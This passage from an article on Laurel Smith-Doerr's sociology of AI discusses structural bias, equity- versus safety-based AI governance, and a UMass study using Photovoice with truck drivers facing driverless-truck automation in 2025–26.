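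Joyce also contrasted structural change with correcting individual bias. In her view, engineers and ethicists in the technology industry tend to look for prejudice in individuals and respond with better sensitivity training. Joyce and her coauthors looked instead to funding and institutions, which they thought strongly shape how people develop and use AI. In the example of the bank, a training course might make the engineers more considerate, but the program would still learn from the same loans. Someone taking a structural approach would ask why the bank rewards its staff only for avoiding defaults, whether a rejected applicant can appeal, and what the law requires.

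Smith-Doerr's studies of ethics training lend this some support, but the contrast leaves out many measures that fall between the two. An engineer who tests a program separately for each racial group, finds a gap and changes the model is correcting the software, rather than an individual's attitudes or the structure of society. Renski and colleagues had recommended such work a year earlier, including redesigned algorithms and better tools for detecting bias. Evidence is needed to tell whether these repairs are enough, and the answer may differ between a bank and a hospital.

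The tone also changed between the two articles. The workshop organizers had argued that neither social scientists nor computer scientists could do the work alone. According to the University of Pennsylvania, the 2021 authors called sociology's theories and methods "uniquely suited" to the study of AI and inequality, and Joyce told Drexel that sociologists should take "a leading role" in shaping AI's future. The examples make a good case for including sociologists, but they don't show that sociologists should lead, because finding out what the program has learned still takes technical skill.

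### The field after 2021

The same eight authors soon wrote as though the field they had called for already existed. In *Five Big Ideas About AI*, Hoffman, Joyce and colleagues (2022) described a recent burst of critical sociology about AI and what they considered distinctive about it, with an emphasis on structural and intersectional inequality. (Intersectional research looks at how disadvantages such as those of race and gender combine.) They published it in *Contexts*, a sociology magazine that also reaches readers outside the discipline.

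Two of the eight authors then edited a special collection in *Socius*. In *A Sociology of Artificial Intelligence*, Joyce and Cruz (2024) called on sociologists to examine the hype around AI and how organizations adopt it, study how AI and social life shape each other, and identify structural changes that would make AI more equitable. The contents, which ASA SKAT lists, were more concrete than the original appeal. For example, Mira Vale wrote about the ethics of AI in digital psychiatry, and Thomas Davidson wrote about generative AI as a research tool for sociologists. The collection shows that scholars were doing the kind of research the 2021 authors had asked for. It is weaker evidence that the 2021 article prompted that research, since two of the article's authors chose the contents and the collection appeared in the same journal.

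In an essay in *Field Theory*, Alondra Nelson, a sociologist outside the group and former acting director of the White House science office, urges social scientists to study AI as a product of institutions, markets and politics, and to ask who benefits and who is harmed (Nelson 2026). Nelson cites two articles from the 2024 collection and a book on search engines and racism by Safiya Noble, one of the eight authors, but not the 2021 article. The omission suggests that the 2021 article was part of a wider movement rather than its source, though it is only one data point, and Nelson also draws on much older work by Max Weber and W. E. B. Du Bois. Nelson writes that a full theory of AI in society "remains to be built".

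### Equity and safety

*Artificial Intelligence Policymaking* (Law and McCall 2024), one of the two articles Nelson cites, contrasts this kind of sociology with the approach that dominates US policy. It distinguishes safety-based from equity-based governance. The Stone Center (2024), an inequality research center where McCall is associate director, published their comparison.

| | Safety-based | Equity-based |
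|---|---|---|
| Goal | Safe AI through efficient management of risks | Equitable AI through protection of rights |
| Main targets | Organizations that develop AI | Organizations in every sector |
| Key document | AI Risk Management Framework (National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2023) | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (White House, 2022) |

Law and McCall considered the safety-based approach inadequate because it paid too little attention to equity and deferred to technology companies, which had voluntarily promised to support it. They wanted sociologists to study corporate power over AI policy and to treat AI as a matter for the whole public. But the two approaches overlapped in practice, and Law and McCall listed President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, under both.

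"Safety" in this comparison is broader than the research field called AI safety. The federal framework covers any danger to life, health, property or the environment, including danger from ordinary software failures. Many AI safety researchers work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and some worry about catastrophes that could kill very large numbers of people. Law and McCall's complaint about deference to companies applies to a policy framework and does not rebut the technical claim that a powerful system might act against its makers' wishes.

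A defender of safety work could reply that equity is of little use if the system is dangerous to everyone. Suppose a medical program makes a harmful error for 0.5 percent of patients in a majority group and 5.5 percent in a minority group that is a tenth of the total. The overall rate is 1 percent, which may look acceptable to someone who checks only the average. Law and McCall's concern is justified here, because that person would miss that the minority's error rate is 11 times the majority's. But a hospital could also make the rates equal by letting the majority's rise to 5.5 percent, which would be fair in a narrow sense and worse for patients. A good evaluation needs to measure both the level of harm and its distribution.

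Some safety researchers already accept that technical work is not enough. Victoria Krakovna and David Krueger, both known for research on alignment, joined Curtis, Iyer and others in writing *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. The agenda was not a reply to Law and McCall, but it undercuts the idea that safety researchers care only about the machine. Data & Society, which studies the social effects of technology, argues in *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) that safety in the real world always depends on bureaucracy, labor and power as well as technical design. The remaining disagreement is largely about priorities, such as how to divide money and attention between harms that people suffer now and disasters that have not happened.

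Smith-Doerr has made no known public statement on alignment or catastrophic risk. Her published work on AI concerns jobs, inequality and the organizations that design the technology, and it does not show whether she agrees with social scientists who reject fears of catastrophe. Two who do, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, call it a scandal in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that 1990s ideas about superintelligent machines still shape the debate.

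Smith-Doerr comes closest to addressing safety in the book she is writing about truck drivers. According to UMass Amherst's *Laurel Smith-Doerr to Study AI and Workplace Inequality*, the book draws on theories of "normal accidents", which hold that some serious accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, however careful the operators are.

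## Truck drivers and the automation of long-haul trucking

Smith-Doerr's planned book comes out of a UMass Amherst project on how automation will change long-haul truckers' work. The NSF awarded the team nearly $2 million over four years, according to UMass Amherst's *Study Aims to Include Truckers when Redefining Trucking*. The university announced the grant in 2023. Shannon Roberts, the engineer who helped run the 2018 workshops, leads the project, with Smith-Doerr, Henry Renski and Shlomo Zilberstein as co-investigators. Roberts chose trucking partly because it offers people with only a high school diploma a way into the middle class.

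Roberts studies how drivers respond to different technologies in simulations. Renski heads the work on skills, licensing and training. UMass Amherst (2023) describes Renski's plan to combine data on the tasks that make up a trucker's job with observations of truckers using driver-assistance technology, so that training programs and regulations can reduce the harm to the people and places most likely to lose work. Smith-Doerr leads a qualitative study of power, asking who benefits when companies bring AI into the workplace. Zilberstein contributes computer science, and Michael Knodler, a civil engineer, is also on the team. The researchers planned to ride along with truckers and to involve them in designing the technology.

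The grant appears to still be active, though the evidence is indirect. A four-year award from 2023 would normally run into 2027, and UMass Amherst described the project as NSF-funded, in the present tense, when it announced Smith-Doerr's 2026–27 fellowship. The NSF's public list of terminated grants cannot confirm the grant's status. Grant Witness (2026), which tracks disruptions to research grants, reported in May that the agency had not updated the list since June 2025.

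### Why the project keeps a driver in the picture

Smith-Doerr told the university that other projects on the future of trucking "assume driverless automation", whereas this one "centers the driver". Roberts said that "we will need a person in the truck". She argued that technology handles consistent situations and predictable people well, but people are not predictable, so it will never be able to react to everything on the road.

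Smith-Doerr was describing a choice about what to study, and that choice makes sense even if many trucks lose their drivers, because the remaining drivers' work will also change. Roberts's argument for her forecast is incomplete because human drivers can't react to everything either. To do without a driver, a company needs a truck that handles ordinary hazards at least as well as a person does and stops safely when it meets one it cannot handle.

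In a joint interview with Roberts and Renski near the start of the project, Smith-Doerr explained why the subject needs an organizational sociologist. She said that bias in automated systems does not come only from individual decisions, because the systems "take on lives of their own". She wanted to know who designs the systems and what the designers imagine about the users.

A reporter's ride in one of these trucks shows why it matters whom designers picture as the user. For NPR's *Will technology provide a boost to truck drivers* (2025), the reporter rode from Dallas toward Houston in a truck automated by Aurora Innovation. Unlike many cars with self-driving features, the truck had no screen showing what it was about to do, because Aurora intended the cab to be empty. When the truck slowed down, the experienced driver on board as an observer could only guess why.

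Smith-Doerr summed up the issue as "Who benefits, who loses, and who decides?" She admitted in the interview that organizations with horizontal ties, which she considers fairer than hierarchies, are "not very good for efficiency". Her research on biotechnology had linked flatter firms to women's advancement but had not measured any loss of efficiency. In trucking, where carriers compete hard on price, this loss gives companies a reason to leave drivers out of decisions unless a union or a law requires companies to include them. The Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, have won some contracts that require a human in the cab of any autonomous truck, NPR reported, but have had less success with legislation.

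### Photovoice by video call

For her part of the project, Smith-Doerr uses Photovoice, a method developed by researchers in anthropology and community-based public health. Participants set the agenda by taking photographs and explaining them.

Colleagues at the university's Labor Center put Smith-Doerr in touch with the Teamsters to help recruit participants, and in September 2025 she went on a trucking radio show to invite drivers of all kinds to take part. Drivers could sign up online for the confidential study, which paid $150 for two Zoom sessions, according to RadioNemo's *Photovoice & the Future of Trucking* (2025). Participants share photographs of technology on the job and tell the researchers the stories behind them, and both the photographs and the stories serve as data.

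Smith-Doerr also planned to ask the engineers who design the automation what they imagine it will do, including whether they expect it to open trucking to more people. In the interview, Roberts asked whether the engineers think about that at all.

*The View from the Truck Cab*, an August 2026 conference paper that appears to come from this project, makes the case for the method. It argues that surveys and interviews are good at collecting workers' responses to a researcher's idea of the problem, but miss how experienced workers already understand it. Suppose a survey asks a driver to rate her trust in automatic braking from one to five. She answers four, and the researchers never learn that her real concern is a camera pointed at her seat. If she instead sends them a photograph of the camera with tape over the lens, they have to discuss surveillance.

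Video calls suit truckers, who are scattered across the country, usually on the move and short of time, but the team still had trouble recruiting them. The paper treats this difficulty as evidence of how little time and attention the job leaves for anything else. It also makes the drivers who took part more likely to be unusual. A trucker who gives up part of a rest break to discuss automation probably has stronger views on it than one who doesn't, and those recruited through the Teamsters belong to a union that is campaigning on the issue. The $150 may attract some who are less committed.

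A driver can photograph a sensor, but not a pay cut or a truck that has not been built. She also cannot safely take a picture while deciding to give a swerving car more room, although this kind of judgment is what is in dispute. *Interrogating the Ethics of Visual Methods*, a critique from disability studies, objects that Photovoice treats what is visible as a stand-in for what is true. The drivers' stories reduce this problem, because a driver can use a picture of an empty parking lot to talk about the night she found nowhere to sleep.

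The team has not published findings or the number of participants. UMass Amherst says the book will discuss how drivers "encounter and resist" the idea that AI can replace human decisions on the job, which suggests a theme that outsiders cannot yet check. When results appear, they may show the range of drivers' concerns but not how common each one is. They may also differ by type of driver. *Visualizing Health in Platform Work by Comparing Freelancers, Couriers, and Taxi Drivers* (Lundh, Kvart and colleagues, 2026), a Photovoice study of platform workers in Sweden, found that attitudes toward autonomy and management by algorithm varied among the three groups. Truckers who own their trucks, drive for a large fleet or work under a union contract could easily differ as much.

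### What drivers write on a forum

In *Truck drivers and autonomous trucks*, Britt, Schuster and colleagues (2025) studied what drivers say unprompted by analyzing 4,245 posts from 1,319 users of the largest trucking forum in the United States. They used a language model to group the posts by topic, and other software to estimate each post's emotion and its stance toward autonomous trucks.

The drivers generally viewed automated trucks unfavorably. They doubted that the trucks would work or that companies would introduce them well, and they feared losing their jobs. Drivers could have both worries if they expected companies to replace them with trucks that weren't ready.

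The study weakens the claim that researchers need Photovoice to hear drivers in their own terms, because the forum's users posted without being asked a research question. It also covers far more people than a series of Zoom calls could. But people who post on a forum select themselves too, and a researcher reading old posts cannot ask a driver what she meant. The forum study is therefore better for seeing which opinions are widespread among people who post, while Photovoice is better for learning what experience lies behind an opinion. If Smith-Doerr's participants are also hostile to automation, it would be less likely that her recruitment methods produced that result.

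### Driverless trucks in late 2026

In mid-2025 Roberts's forecast still looked fairly safe. Aurora had launched a "driverless" freight service between Dallas and Houston that May. But it moved its observer back into the front seat after the truck manufacturer Paccar objected to running its vehicles without a person at the ready, Overdrive reported in *When will owner-operators have to compete with truly 'driverless' trucks?* (2025). Kodiak, a rival developer, had four unmanned trucks, all on private oilfield roads. That autumn Aurora was operating only five trucks, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025).

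The technology advanced quickly over the next year. By late July 2026, Aurora had put a second fleet on the road with nobody behind the wheel, using trucks from a different manufacturer. It expected to have 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year and planned to build them at a rate of 1,000 a year from October (Aurora, 2026). Aurora had said in its *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that the new trucks would not need the observer. Mogg (2026) reported in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks* that some of the autonomous trucks on Texas roads had no backup driver by October.

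Kodiak's highway program lagged behind Aurora's. Kodiak still had an observer on its Dallas–Houston route in September and planned to remove that person by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). By June, it had fitted its system to 35 trucks in the Texas oilfields.

California issued its first permits for testing self-driving trucks in August, to Aurora and Kodiak, days after the Teamsters sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The US Department of Transportation was updating federal regulations so that automated and human-driven vehicles could share the highways (Garner-Bunch, 2026, *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks*).

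The forecast that every truck will need a person was therefore wrong if taken literally, but it is still unclear whether most trucks will need one. The United States has roughly 2.1 million heavy-duty truck drivers, according to FreightWaves' *Driverless days ahead*, so 200 driverless trucks would amount to about one for every 10,000 drivers. Developers have also started with fixed routes and long stretches of highway, where the driving is simplest.

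Aurora's safety record is good but short. The company reports hundreds of thousands of driverless miles without a collision attributed to its system, and Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, put the total at 440,000 miles by June. Either a safe system or luck could produce that record. If the trucks caused one collision every 147,000 miles on average, they would cause about three in 440,000 miles, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 percent, so the record is good evidence that the true rate is lower. But a human driver who covered 100,000 miles a year at that rate would cause a collision about every year and a half, a poor record. Fatal crashes are much rarer than collisions in general, so Aurora needs many more miles to show how its trucks' fatal crash rate compares with that of human drivers.

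The idea that AI cannot replace human judgment is more plausible when applied to the whole sociotechnical system than to the truck alone. A. J. Jenkins, the observer on the NPR ride, had helped train the software, which Aurora built partly from recordings of him and other drivers at the wheel. In 2025 the logistics company DHL was using autonomous trucks with safety drivers aboard. It told Overdrive that it needed more local drivers for the beginning and end of each trip, and more staff at the hubs for security checks and trip planning.

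Smith-Doerr's question about who decides is just as relevant to driverless trucks, because people still make decisions about them, though they may no longer be the people on the road. Before a snowstorm, a driver might refuse to set out because her life is at risk. If the truck has no driver, someone at a hub or head office makes that choice. That person has less to fear from the ice and may have a delivery deadline to meet.

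### Who loses if the trucks work

Steve Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania who drove trucks for thousands of miles to research a book, assumes that driverless trucks will arrive. In his report *Driverless?*, he examined leading technology firms' plan to have autonomous trucks handle highways while people drive on local streets. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's summary, he concluded that this could replace many of the best long-distance jobs and push the industry toward low-wage gig work. Viscelli thinks predictions that nearly all 2.1 million drivers could lose their jobs are too high, because they include kinds of trucking that companies are unlikely to automate soon. He thinks people should be as concerned about jobs getting worse as about job losses.

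Aurora's president, Ossa Fisher, told NPR almost the opposite, that the company is automating the least desirable jobs. Both descriptions fit some drivers. Turnover at the big long-haul fleets has averaged more than 90 percent a year for over two decades, so many of those jobs must be hard to bear. But Mike Bradshaw, a Teamster who hauls cars, said he looks for runs of thousands of miles because they pay well. Which drivers lose work depends on which long-distance jobs carriers automate first, and carriers save more by automating well-paid ones.

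In an interview for FreightWaves' *‘When rates really suck and drivers take it on the chin’*, Viscelli also explained how driver-assistance technology can lower wages even though a driver stays in the truck. Inexperienced drivers are cheap to hire, but they have more of the serious crashes that cost companies millions. If software prevents those crashes, a company can hire beginners, train them less and replace them when they leave. The job becomes safer, but it requires less skill and pays less.

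Roberts hopes that automation will make trucking more accessible to women, minorities and veterans, which is one of the UMass project's aims. But the same change that lets more people do the job also makes each of them easier to replace, so newcomers could enter trucking just as it stops being a route to the middle class. UMass Amherst presented the project as a contribution to the debate over whether automation will remove skills from the job or create new ones. The only likely way Viscelli saw for drivers to gain much skill was for one driver to take charge of several autonomous trucks traveling together. For other drivers, he proposes minimum legal standards for wages, hours and conditions, so that companies cannot compete by paying drivers less.

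### Normal accidents and future imaginaries

In the book she plans to write during the Russell Sage fellowship, Smith-Doerr will use two bodies of theory to interpret what the drivers told her. One is the theory of normal accidents, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. In Perrow's account, the systems at risk are both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex when its parts can affect each other in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled when one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Adding a safety device can make matters worse, because it is another part that can interact with the rest.

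Software shared by a fleet of trucks could cause a normal accident in this sense, whereas a burst tire on a single truck would not be one. Jenkins recalled that Aurora's early trucks weaved in their lane until a system update fixed the problem. An update with a hidden fault could reach just as many trucks, and hundreds of them might then make the same mistake in the same conditions.

A person in the cab could catch such a mistake, but only if she is alert and still knows how to drive well. In *Human-Technology Partnerships in the Era of Trucking Automation*, Garg and Hoffman, two students of Roberts's, analyzed a 2025 workshop with 11 people from different parts of the industry. They found that drivers were moving from operating the vehicle to supervising the automation, and that poorly matched training and regulation could overload them or erode their skills. Eleven people are too few to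 show how common this is, but the finding suggests that a driver who sits idle for hours may not be much of a safeguard.

The theory is also little help in estimating how often accidents will happen. Crashes involving large trucks killed more than 15,000 people in the United States from 2021 to 2023. Kodiak cites that figure in its case for automation, though Overdrive pointed out that most of the human error behind truck crashes is not the trucker's. Driverless trucks that crashed much less often could save lives overall, even if they sometimes failed in ways no human driver would.

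The book's other source is STS research on future imaginaries, the shared pictures of the future that guide what people design, fund and accept. Aurora, for example, called the service it launched in 2025 driverless while an observer sat in the cab. The word therefore described Aurora's goal, and customers and regulators could start planning around it.

The "driver shortage" is another such picture. The American Trucking Associations, which represents carriers, has long said that drivers keep changing jobs because there are too few of them. Drivers blame low pay and bad schedules. If the carriers are right, driverless trucks will mostly do work that companies can't find drivers for, and Fisher can fairly promise today's drivers that they will have work until they retire. But if pay and schedules are the cause, the trucks give companies a way to avoid improving the job.

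Roberts's picture of a lasting partnership between driver and truck is also an imaginary, and it shaped the project from the start. Smith-Doerr will need to examine it as closely as the companies' version. The drivers she interviewed may well be right about what automation will do to their pay but wrong about what the trucks can do, and a book about their resistance has to assess those two judgments separately.
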